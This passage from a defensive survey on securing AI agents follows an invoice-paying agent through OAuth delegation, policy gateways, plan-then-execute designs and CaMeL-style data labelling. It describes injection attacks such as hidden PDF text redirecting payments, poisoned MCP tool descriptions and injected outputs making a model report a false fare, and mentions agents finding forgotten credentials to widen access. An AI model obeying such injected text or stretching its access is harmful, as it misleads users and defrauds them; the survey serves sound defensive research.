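If an attacker takes over the scheduling sub-agent, it can propose a payment to account B, but that payment isn't in *P*₃ and the payment service should reject it. An attacker who takes over the invoice agent gets all of *P*₁ and can pass any part of it down the chain. Attenuation stops a compromised agent from gaining the authority of those above it, but it doesn't protect the agents below. The payment service should still reject a payment to account B here, because *P*₁ covers only accounts on file. If *P*₁ had allowed any payment up to 5,000 euros, the agents could pay the attacker without breaking the rule.

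The OpenID Foundation warns of a related problem it calls privilege accumulation. If one agent can use email and another can use financial systems, an agent that can impersonate both has the permissions of both. Attenuation alone doesn't prevent this, because their combined permissions may still be narrower than Dana's. The company also has to control which agents can call which others. Otherwise, an agent that reads PDFs and has no payment rights can ask the payments agent to pay account B, making the payments agent the confused deputy.

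### Why long chains are hard

The final service in a chain often can't identify where a request began. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to their personal agent, then to a specialised agent, then to an outside company's agent. The final service may receive only the last agent's name.

Token exchange partly solves this by letting an `act` field contain another `act` field. The scheduling sub-agent's token could list the payments sub-agent, with the invoice agent nested inside that entry. But Jones and colleagues make the earlier names informational, so a service may base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The payment service can log that an unfamiliar document-reading agent took part, but under the standard it can't refuse the payment for that reason.

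The standard doesn't guarantee attenuation either. It recommends limiting the scope of delegated rights but leaves the limits to each company's server, so whoever configures that server has to make sure a new token never permits more than the old one.

Revocation also takes longer to take effect in a chain, because exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them. Suppose every token lasts ten minutes, and an administrator revokes the invoice agent's token just after the server has exchanged it for the payments sub-agent's token. Just before that second token expires, the payments sub-agent can exchange it for one that gives the scheduling sub-agent ten more minutes of access. Access can therefore continue for almost 20 minutes after the revocation unless the server also revokes the later tokens or limits their expiry times.

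### Transaction Tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that covers a single piece of work inside one trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls and policies. Each domain has one service that issues these tokens. When a request arrives from outside, the system that receives it exchanges the user's ordinary token for a transaction token, and each later service passes that token on unmodified. The token contains a transaction number, the user's identity, the purpose and a set of details that must stay the same throughout. In the paper's example, the details describe an order for 100 Microsoft shares and the token is valid for six minutes.

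For Dana, the details could include the supplier, the amount and the account. A compromised scheduling sub-agent then couldn't replace account A with account B without invalidating the signature. But the signature only protects the details from changes made after the token service signs them. If an agent that has already read the PDF supplies the details, the service might sign account B, and every later system would receive account B with a valid signature. The draft allows the token service to work out the details itself, so Dana's company could have it look up the account in the supplier file.

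Tulshibagwale and colleagues require attenuation. A transaction token's scope can't exceed that of the token exchanged for it, and the issuing service must refuse the request if it can't determine the original scope. A system later in the chain may ask for a replacement with less authority, but not more. Because a replacement can outlast the original, they recommend limiting how many times a service replaces a token.

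A copied transaction token works until it expires, unless each service records the transaction numbers it has already received. This isn't always practical, for example when several copies of a service share no memory. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would extend the scheme to AI agents with the same rules for issuing and replacing tokens and no new token types.

### Reaching another company's systems

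Transaction tokens work only inside the trust domain, and Dana's bank is outside it. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can get access in another domain. The agent asks its own company's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the bank's authorization server. The bank's server checks the signature with a public key it already trusts, identifies Dana and issues its own access token. If it can't identify her, it must refuse the request.

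The company's server may add, remove or change information in the grant. This helps protect privacy, since a bank doesn't need to know the names of internal sub-agents. But the bank also sees only as much of the delegation chain as the company chooses to reveal, and has to trust the company for the rest.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) applies this method to the common case in which two applications use the same identity provider for employee logins. Today one application usually gets access to another by asking the user to approve the connection, and the identity provider has no view of the connection. Under the proposal, the identity provider issues the grant, and the second application's authorization server decides whether to accept it and what access to give. The paper's listed uses include an AI agent using external tools.

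The user no longer has to approve each connection at the second application. This is probably better for a company, because an administrator can see the connections and apply one policy to all of them. But a careless policy affects every employee it covers, and Dana may not know when her agent gains access to something new.

Most of these specifications are still IETF drafts. An individual draft is a proposal that becomes a working-group draft if a committee adopts it.

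| Specification | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones and colleagues) | January 2020 | Published as a proposed standard, RFC 8693 |
| Identity chaining across domains (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | Revision 17, July 2026 | In the queue for publication |
| Transaction Tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Revision 11, July 2026 | Working-group consensus, with submission for approval planned for December 2026 |
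| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (Parecki and colleagues) | Revision 4, May 2026 | Working-group draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile (McGuinness) | April 2026 | Individual draft |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents (Raut) | May 2026 | Individual draft |

Builders can rely on token exchange now and on identity chaining fairly soon. Some details of the others will probably change.

### Narrowing authority to one task

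The example token above has the scope `payments:create`, which permits any payment to anyone. Scopes are usually short fixed labels like this one, and a company would need a very long list of them to cover every combination of payee and amount. NIST traces Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a published OAuth extension, to concern about such broad labels. With RAR, the agent's software requests permission as structured data. "Pay up to 5,000 euros to suppliers on file" might become:

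```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["schedule"],
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max_per_payment": "5000.00",
    "max_total": "25000.00",
    "payee_account": "must_match_supplier_file"
  }]
}
```

The company defines the `supplier_payment` type and its fields, and the payment service needs code to interpret them. If that code doesn't compare the payee's account with the supplier file, the last field has no effect.

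Writing the permission as data also exposes an ambiguity. "Up to 5,000 euros" could apply to each payment or to the whole run. If it applies to each payment, the agent could make six payments of 4,200 euros, for a total of 25,200 euros. The `max_total` field would stop the sixth. The payment service has to keep a running total to enforce this limit, because the token doesn't change as the agent spends money. The attenuation rule has the same gap, since it limits individual requests but not their sum.

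### One request through the checkpoint

With these pieces in place, Dana's company can check the payment to account B as it happens. The OpenID Foundation recommends sending tool calls through a gateway, which acts as the policy enforcement point. The process might go as follows.

1. The model writes a call to schedule a payment of 4,200 euros to the supplier at account B. The call contains no credential.
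2. The gateway stops the call and verifies the agent's identity. It also checks that the payment tool is the genuine one.
3. The gateway sends a question to the policy decision point. It names the subject (the invoice agent, acting for Dana), the action (schedule a payment), the resource (account B) and the context (the supplier and the amount).
4. The decision point looks up the supplier, finds account A on file and answers no.
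5. The gateway blocks the call and logs the refusal. If the answer had been yes, it would have obtained a short-lived token for this operation alone and forwarded the call.

AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, standardises the format of the question and answer in steps 3 and 4. Without a common format, each gateway needs custom code for each policy product. NIST expects the standard to make detailed authorization easier to deploy widely. AuthZEN doesn't supply the rules, though, so a company whose policy doesn't mention payee accounts would still get an approval in the correct format.

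Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Its authorization rules, as revised in 2025, are optional and build on OAuth. A tool server that follows them must accept only tokens meant for that server, so that a token for a calendar tool doesn't work at the bank. It also must not pass the agent's token on to another service. The tool server, or a gateway in front of it, still has to decide whether an authorized agent may pay a particular account.

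A tool may also change after someone approves it. The OpenID Foundation describes research in which a harmless-looking MCP tool, such as a "random fact of the day" server, later changed its behaviour to steal data or manipulate other tools. The model reads each tool's description to decide how to use it, so a malicious server can also put instructions to the model there. A gateway could compare the current description with the approved one, but it would still have to check the calls that follow.

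### Setting permissions for an unpredictable agent

Least privilege requires knowing in advance what access a program needs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes and may need a tool that nobody anticipated. If its permissions are too narrow, the agent fails at ordinary tasks, and if they are broad enough for every possible task, they offer little protection. NIST also notes that agents can try many routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

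The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as research or programming. Dana's case is easier because her agent's acceptable results are easier to predict than its steps. It might search the mailbox in any order and consult any number of purchase orders, but it should only pay suppliers, at known accounts, for amounts that match. A company can grant broad read access and still be strict about actions that move money or send data out. It has to be careful about combining the two, since an agent with broad read access and any outside channel can leak a lot of data.

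Just-in-time access is one way to handle needs that nobody foresaw. The agent starts with few permissions and requests temporary access to others when it needs them. This limits the permissions an attacker gains by taking over an idle agent. But a compromised executor can also request permissions and give a convincing reason for each, so a rule or a person outside the model still has to judge the request. NIST observes that just-in-time access isn't yet universal, even though zero-trust systems are increasingly common.

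Another approach derives the permissions from the user's request. *Progent* (2025), a system for controlling agents' privileges, sets rules for both the tools an agent can call and the arguments it can pass. Developers can write the rules, or a language model can generate them from the request and update them during the task. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the rules. These rules are more precise than AgentDojo's defence of disabling unneeded tools, which can't help when the user's task and the attack both need the same tool, such as one for making payments.

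If the model generates the rules before the agent opens any PDFs, the hidden text can't influence them. But "pay this week's invoices" contains no account numbers, so the rules have to refer to the supplier file or leave the account unspecified. If the model later updates the rules using what the agent has read, an attacker may be able to get it to add account B. Updates that only remove permissions avoid this risk, although an attacker could still use them to stop the agent from working.

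### When human approval helps

A company can also ask Dana for approval. She knows things that no policy contains, such as that a supplier mentioned changing banks last week. But frequent requests can cause approval fatigue. NIST argues that people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without thinking, and that the resulting record is then poor evidence that anyone consented.

NIST's evidence is an analogy with repeated login prompts, not a measurement of people supervising agents. The problem may be worse with agents. Someone who gets a login prompt without trying to log in has a reason to be suspicious, whereas most requests from Dana's agent are legitimate and arrive when she expects them. If it sends her 120 requests a week and one in a thousand comes from an attack, she would go more than eight weeks, on average, between requests she should refuse. She would probably stop reading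 each one carefully.

Approval is more likely to work when the system asks for it rarely and about something Dana can judge. A useful prompt would be "This invoice gives account B, but the account on file is A. Pay B?" If the prompt were only "Pay 4,200 euros to this supplier?", she would have no reason to refuse, because the supplier and amount are both right. Ordinary software should write the question from the actual tool call and the supplier file, since a compromised agent could leave out the discrepancy. The gateway should then permit only the exact payment she saw. Dana may still have to phone the supplier on a known number, because the PDF isn't proof that its own account details are genuine.

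A user could also approve a set of actions together. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of prompts. Dana could review one list of suppliers, accounts and amounts instead of approving each step separately, although she would need to review it again if the plan changed.

MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user questions, which NIST considers useful for clarifying how to complete a task. It could also be used to ask Dana for her password, and an agent that got it would be impersonating her again. MCP's specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. A company can reinforce this by telling employees that no agent will ever ask for a password.

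### The payment that passes

Suppose Dana's company has set all of this up, but its policy reads "the invoice agent may pay registered suppliers up to 5,000 euros". The payment to account B still passes because the supplier is registered, the amount is 4,200 euros and no rule mentions the account. The company has an accurate record of which agent made the payment and for whom.

A rule requiring payment to the account on file would stop this payment, but a new supplier has no account on file. The first account number must come from somewhere else, often the PDF. A commenter on NIST's post describes the general difficulty, which is that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

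## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but in the usual loop the model reads each tool result before choosing its next action. If Dana's agent opens ten PDFs written by strangers, any of those strangers could influence what the agent does next.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts this loop, known as ReAct (short for "reason and act"), with plan-then-execute. A planner writes the whole sequence of steps before any tool returns untrusted text, and the agent then carries out only those steps. Text in a PDF can still corrupt a value that a later step uses, but it no longer affects which step comes next. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

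*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models the difference formally, using a bill from AgentDojo's banking tests. The bill contains text instructing the agent to pay the attacker as well. If the agent's model follows that instruction, the agent pays the attacker and then the bill. An agent running a plan with a single payment command that it never returns to pays at most once, however persuasive the text is. This limit doesn't determine who receives the payment.

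### From two models to a fixed plan

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant made of two models and ordinary software he calls the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller passes work between them, for example when a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

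1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names, so instructions in the email never reach it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick a category from a fixed list. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

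Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, it makes the assistant worse to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats its purpose. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user into pasting private data into the attacker's website. Willison later praised CaMeL for fixing a flaw in his design by checking where the data in each step may go.

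Willison's privileged model can still choose its actions one at a time, as long as it sees only variable names in place of untrusted content. Plan-then-execute fixes the actions before the agent reads any of that content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite AgentDojo's defence of disabling unneeded tools as an example of the pattern, though a rough one, because it fixes which tools may run but not how often or in what order.

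### The invoice plan under attack

A stricter version comes from Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a system that calls its planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a fixed interpreter runs it. The interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder steps. For "pay this week's invoices", a plan of this sort might be:

```
1  messages = search_mail(folder="Invoices", received="this week")
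2  for each attachment in messages:
       invoices += read_invoice(attachment)
                   -> {supplier, number, amount, account}
3  matched = match_purchase_orders(invoices)
4  for each invoice in matched:
       schedule_payment(supplier, amount, account)
5  show_dana("Payments scheduled:", matched)
```

The planner wrote this plan before anyone opened an email. Suppose the quarantined model reads the white text in step 2 and follows its instructions completely. It has no mail tool and can only fill in four fields. If it writes "forward the supplier list" in the supplier field, step 3 looks for a supplier of that name and finds none. If it fills in the fields normally, the interpreter matches the invoice, schedules the payment, shows Dana the result and stops. No step fetches the supplier list or sends an email.

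The payment to account B still goes through, because step 4 takes the account number from step 2. Stopping the payment requires rules about data as well as a fixed plan.

A payment command runs at most once unless it is in a loop. Step 4 pays once per invoice, and the quarantined model's output determines how many invoices are recorded for each PDF, so a compromised model could return the same invoice six times. The interpreter should therefore accept only one record per attachment, and step 3 should use each purchase order only once.

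Step 5 displays text that came from a stranger. Willison warns that an assistant can leak data through a link the user clicks, or through an image whose web address contains the data. The image leaks the data as soon as it loads. The interpreter should therefore show the supplier names as plain text.

The attacker could have done more if Dana had also asked for a summary to be emailed to her accountant. The plan would then have included an email step, and the hidden text could have changed the body of that email. It could not have changed the recipient if the planner had already written the accountant's address into the plan.

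Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with its data checks switched off, which left the fixed plan as the main defence. Four of the 949 attacks succeeded, all in a single banking task. This is weak evidence for planning first, because the attacks did not adapt to the defence and some recent models resist AgentDojo's fixed goals about as well without a plan. The structural argument is stronger, but it depends on how the builder separates planning from execution.

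### What keeps the plan fixed

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a plan as a finite list of commands and compares an agent that must follow the list with one whose model may insert other calls. A compromised executor cannot rewrite the plan if every run stays within what the plan allows, whatever the untrusted text contains. Five conditions together ensure this, and if any one is missing, an attack becomes possible again.

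**The planner sees only trusted input.** Suppose a developer gives Dana's planner the subject lines of this week's emails to improve its plans. An attacker can then use a subject line to add a sixth step that forwards the supplier list, and the interpreter will run it like any other step. *PlanGuard* (2026) restricts its planner to the user's instruction and the definitions of the available tools.

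The same attack can recur through saved results. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, it also reads the instructions hidden there. SPA shows the planner only each stored item's format, the request that produced it, and a description the planner wrote before the item existed.

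**The executor cannot write to the plan.** Many agents keep their plan as a to-do list in a working folder, where any tool that can save a file can also add a line to the list. The interpreter should store the plan where the executor has no write access. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run, so an altered action needs a new approval, and each approval can be used only once. A builder could protect a whole plan the same way by recording its hash when the planner finishes and refusing to run any plan with a different hash.

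**Results come back as data or as names that the planner never reads.** *Twin Agent* (2026) formally defines the privileged agent's action as a function whose input for untrusted information is always empty. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) show what can happen without this restriction by attacking IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs every app in its own sealed environment but passes the apps' raw output to a central model. A user asked two ride-hailing apps for a fare. One app returned instructions along with its answer, and the central model then reported an inflated price for the other app, even though the two apps never communicated directly.

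Error messages, like other tool results, can expose the planner to untrusted content. If a PDF reader fails and quotes the offending text in its error, a planner that reads the error also reads that text. SPA sends no errors back to its planner and ends the request instead. This is safe but wasteful, and letting the agent recover would require a safe way to replan.

**Ordinary code moves from one step to the next.** IsolateGPT writes a detailed plan but discards the order of the steps, keeping only a list of apps it may call, and a model chooses which to call next. In another of the attacks by Li and colleagues, an app's output claimed that all fare-calculating apps were compromised and used for illegal activities. The model stopped before calling the second app, and the user got a vague message about a technical problem. If a model chose the steps in Dana's agent, it could skip the purchase-order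 check or run the payment step twice.

The executor may still contain a model. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, it can be anything from a simple loop that calls functions to a full ReAct agent assigned to one step. With a ReAct agent, injected text regains control within that step, so they recommend giving the executor only the tools the step needs. An executor adding up a total, for example, should have a calculator but no way to send email.

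PlanGuard compromises by letting an ordinary agent run and comparing each call with the isolated planner's plan. If the tool isn't in the plan, ordinary code blocks the call. If the tool is in the plan but an argument differs, a second model judges whether the call fits the user's intent, because harmless differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek" are common. A call with account B would also use a planned tool with an unexpected argument, so the decision about it would again depend on a model.

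**The components run in separate processes with separate rights.** A malicious PDF could bypass the language model by exploiting a bug in the PDF reader to run its own code. If the reader shares a process with the interpreter, that code can overwrite the plan in memory or take the payment credential. *Parallax* (2026) adapts its remedy from OpenSSH, the remote-login software, whose developers split it so that the part handling connections from unknown users has few privileges. Parallax puts the model in one process and the code that carries out actions in another, which the model's process cannot modify.

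Li and colleagues divide the work further in ACE, where one worker steps through the plan but cannot call any app. It must go through an orchestrator, which starts each app in its own container with only the privileges that app needs. SPA can run tools in containers with no network access and a read-only file system, but it also lets a deployer run them inside the agent's own process, without this protection. Some attacks can break out of containers, and Li and colleagues treat those as out of scope.

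### Six patterns and the work they allow

A fixed plan is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model sees no results from its actions | Choosing from a fixed menu, such as sending a customer a link to their last order |
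| Plan-then-execute | Results cannot change which actions run | Tasks whose steps follow from the request, such as emailing today's schedule to a named person |
| Map-reduce | A document cannot affect how the agent reads the others | Sorting or scoring many documents, such as CVs or product reviews |
| Dual model | The model with tools reads no untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Finding a value in a text and passing it to a tool, such as an email address |
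| Code-then-execute | Results cannot change a program that the model wrote beforehand | Longer tasks in which the program passes values between tools and models |
| Context-minimization | The user's wording cannot shape the final answer | Answering from a database or a medicine leaflet |

The action-selector is the safest pattern but also the least useful, because an agent that never sees a result cannot read an invoice. Context-minimization protects against malicious users and users who paste in an attacker's text, so it would do nothing about Dana's PDF.

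Map-reduce suits the job of finding the month's invoices and sending them to accounting, which is close to Dana's. A separate model reads each file and gives only a yes or no answer on whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but it can't make the agent open or send anything else. Dana's plan combines this isolation with two other patterns by fixing the steps in advance and reading each PDF with a model that has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because they don't expect any single one to cover every threat.

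A fixed plan limits some agents more than others. An email and calendar assistant will probably lose little, since the order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Its plan does need loops, because a request to notify "my regular collaborators" doesn't specify how many people that is. A database agent loses more because it can no longer look at the results of a query, notice that they don't answer the question and try another.

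A fixed plan also protects very little if its tools are too general. One of their case studies is an assistant that tidies files using the commands `find` and `mv`. An attacker who can influence the arguments can use the same two commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Dana's plan is safer partly because `schedule_payment` can do only one thing.

Programming agents are the hardest case because they have to read other people's code and documentation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. In a post about their paper, Willison wonders whether even this is safe, since an attacker could name a method `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, a reference to a command that deletes files. His doubt seems justified, because a length limit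 makes an attack harder to write but doesn't rule it out. A number, a date or an item from a known list is much safer to pass back, but an agent can't learn an unfamiliar library from those alone.

### Planning without seeing the tools

A planner normally reads the descriptions of installed tools before it writes the plan, and a malicious developer can hide instructions in them. Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) to avoid this.

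ACE's planner sees only the user's request. It invents the tools it needs, called abstract apps. Each has a name, a description and a list of inputs and outputs, but no working code. For a request to summarise a file, the planner might invent `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer` and write a short program that uses them. The program is in a restricted form of Python that allows branches and limited loops, so that ordinary code can analyse every possible run in advance.

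A second stage then looks for installed apps to do the work. It first compares descriptions numerically and discards those that are too dissimilar. A model then checks each remaining pair of abstract and installed apps separately to see whether the installed one can do the job, so a malicious description can't make the model leave out a competitor. The description may still get its own app chosen, but it can't change the steps. If several apps fit, ACE favors a combination that needs fewer privileges, then checks that private data won't flow to an app without clearance for it.

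The model also writes a small adapter when the inputs and outputs don't match. An adapter can reorder arguments or drop an unneeded output, but it can't supply missing information. Suppose Dana's planner invents a payment tool that takes a supplier's name and an amount, but the bank's tool also requires an account number. Either the match fails, or the adapter passes a wrong value and the call fails later. The planner might also imagine a single `PayInvoice` tool that fits no installed tool, because the company has separate tools for matching and paying invoices.

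Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which an app returns a malicious response. None of the attackers' apps ran. This follows from the design, since no model reads what an app returns. How much ACE could still do is more informative. In the best configuration, it matched the right app in 82.1% of cases and ran it successfully in 91.7% of those, for an overall success rate of 75.2%. With GPT-4o both planning and matching, the overall rate was 47.2%.

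Longer plans are more likely to fail at matching, because one missing tool stops the whole request. If each match succeeded independently 82.1% of the time, all four matches in a four-tool plan would succeed in only about 45% of runs. In SPA's optional mode based on ACE's idea, about 75% of AgentDojo runs stopped because a tool had no match. With its data checks off and no attack, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks when the planner could see the real tools and 14.1% when it could not. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and considered at most three candidates for each tool, so a stronger model might do considerably better.

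Abstract planning is probably not worth using at Dana's company, which has a handful of tools and can review their descriptions by hand, then lock them. The method makes more sense on a platform where anyone can publish an app.

### Telling an enforced split from a prompted one

A developer can also create a planner and an executor just by writing two prompts, one for planning and one for carrying out the plan, that share a single conversation. Once the executor opens the PDF, the hidden text is in the planner's context too. The executor's prompt may forbid departing from the plan, but the hidden text could lead the model to ignore that instruction. Using two different models doesn't help if the software copies the full conversation to both.

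A system with a separate planner does not necessarily fix its plan before reading untrusted content. *Parallax* uses separate processes to keep planning apart from execution, but its planning model also reads untrusted input. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a planner that reads emails and web pages but has no permission to act, and a worker that acts but never reads the raw text. In both designs an attacker can change the plan, and safety depends on the checks that each proposed action must pass. These designs may suit tasks that no one can plan in advance, but they do not ensure that the agent will keep to its original steps.

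Jing's system has a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and the gate makes its decisions outside the model. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when every proposed action ran directly and 7.7% of the time in the deployed system. The gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. Because the comparison is with no gate, these figures don't measure how much better it is to enforce the split between planning and execution than to prompt the model to follow it.

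An assessor can find out which kind of split an agent has without devising an injection attack. For example, the assessor can put an unusual string in a PDF, run the agent and search everything the software sent to the planner. If the string turns up, the planner is reading untrusted content. Its absence is less conclusive, because a summary or an error message might contain the same content in other words, so the assessor also needs to trace where the code sends each result.

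A more direct test replaces the executor's model with a short script that returns whatever an attacker would want, such as a call to email out the supplier list. The call runs if the split exists only in prompts, but if the system enforces the split, the interpreter rejects the call because no step in the plan allows it. The test uses a script because a model that happens to resist injection can make a prompted split look secure until someone writes a better-worded injection. The assessor can then log in with the executor's own account and check that it can neither edit the stored plan nor call the payment service directly.

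## Controlling the data that fills in the plan

The plan for Dana's invoices can run exactly as the planner wrote it and still pay the attacker, because it leaves the account number blank and the author of the PDF supplies it. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't check whether the text someone types into a form is true.

Girrens and Wang point out that an attack on data flow doesn't need an injected instruction. An attacker could use a normal-looking invoice with account B printed in place of account A. The quarantined model would copy the number correctly, and a filter searching for suspicious instructions would find none.

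To stop this payment, the software has to keep a record of where each value came from until a tool uses it. The general technique is called information-flow control. Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976, and several groups have applied it to AI agents since 2025.

### How CaMeL tracks values

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which adds this record-keeping to Willison's pair of models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how the parts fit together. They would handle Dana's request as follows.

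1. The privileged model reads the request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the values that the program produces.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model as if it were a function. This model has no tools. It reads the PDF and returns the supplier, invoice number, amount and account.
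4. The interpreter stores each value with two tags. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "readers" records who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", which is confusing because Hardy's capabilities carry the right to use something. CaMeL's describe the history of a value and are closer to labels.

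A simplified policy for Dana's payment tool might be:

```python
COMPANY_RECORDS = {"dana", "purchase_orders", "supplier_file"}

def check_schedule_payment(supplier, amount, account):
    if not account.sources <= COMPANY_RECORDS:
        return deny("The account number is not from company records")
    return allow()
```

The function accepts only listed sources, so an unanticipated source fails the check. The hidden text can make the quarantined model return any account number the attacker chooses, but it can't remove the tag, because the interpreter adds the tag afterwards and no model handles it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces this arrangement in a small formal language, with an email as the example. The quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted message, and the address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program passes it.

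### How labels combine

Programs compute most of their values from other values, so the interpreter needs a rule for labelling the results. The usual rule is pessimistic. A computed value gets the least trusted integrity label among its inputs, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If *v* depends on *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with integrity *I* and a set of permitted readers *R*, then

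*I*(*v*) = the least trusted of *I*(*x*₁), …, *I*(*x*ₙ)

*R*(*v*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ).

A call may go ahead if each argument is at least as trusted as the policy requires and everyone who would receive an argument is permitted to read it.

The second condition protects the supplier list. Suppose Dana and two colleagues, Ed and Femi, are allowed to read the list, while Dana, Femi and the company's accountant are allowed to read the payment report. A message that draws on both can go only to Dana and Femi. The attacker's address is in neither group of readers, so the interpreter would refuse to send the list there even if Dana's own request had put an email step in the plan.

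The first condition covers the account number, and here the result depends on how the plan finds it.

| Value passed to the payment tool | What it depends on | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Account B, copied from the invoice | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Account A, looked up under the supplier name on the invoice | The supplier file and the PDF | Untrusted |
| Account A, looked up under the supplier name on the purchase order | The supplier file and the purchase orders | Trusted |

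The cautious label in the middle row is justified, even though account A is correct and comes from the company's own file, because the PDF's contents determined which entry was read. A dishonest supplier already on file could put its own name on someone else's invoice and collect the payment.

Dana's planner can avoid the problem by starting from the purchase orders, provided that the attacker can't edit those or the supplier file:

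```
1  orders   = open_purchase_orders(due="this week")
2  invoices = read_invoices(search_mail(folder="Invoices"))
3  for each order in orders:
       account = supplier_file(order.supplier)
       if an invoice matches order.number and order.amount:
           schedule_payment(order.supplier, order.amount, account)
```

Now the supplier, amount and account all come from company records. The PDFs affect only whether each payment happens. A forged invoice could at most trigger a genuine payment to a genuine supplier, perhaps before the goods arrive. Security researchers call this influence an implicit flow, because the PDFs affect a decision instead of supplying a value. The systems described below handle it in different ways.

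### What CaMeL's protection costs

In other teams' tests, CaMeL has stopped attacks well but often failed to finish the user's task. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo through an adapter, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the usual agent loop. Under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 attack cases, compared with 356 for SecureClaw. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL much more favorably, reporting that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance.

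Much of the difference may come from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and counted how many it completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

These models are capable and wrote workable programs for most of the tasks, but the policies then blocked about two thirds of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The paper's own system, ELBA, also completed fewer tasks, with 14 to 18 without the policies and 8 to 10 with them. Slack is a hard case because so many of its tasks act on what somebody posted in a channel, so these results are weak evidence of how an email assistant would perform. But turning the policies off would allow the payment to account B again.

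*MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL runs that ended with the task unfinished. A task can be completed only if the privileged model writes one well-formed program, the interpreter can run it, and each call carries the tags that the policy requires. Some models write such programs more reliably than others.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task, the largest increase of any defence it tested. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slower running to long programs, rewrites after errors and extra calls to the quarantined model. Dana probably wouldn't mind paying three times as much for a weekly invoice run, but a company answering millions of customer messages might.

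*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tracks values in a single loop, without splitting the agent in two, and enforces the rules through a programming language's types. Its utility is comparable to CaMeL's. One attack in the benchmark succeeded. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted reviews into which the attacker had inserted a recommendation for hotel B. The policy permitted this because it allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

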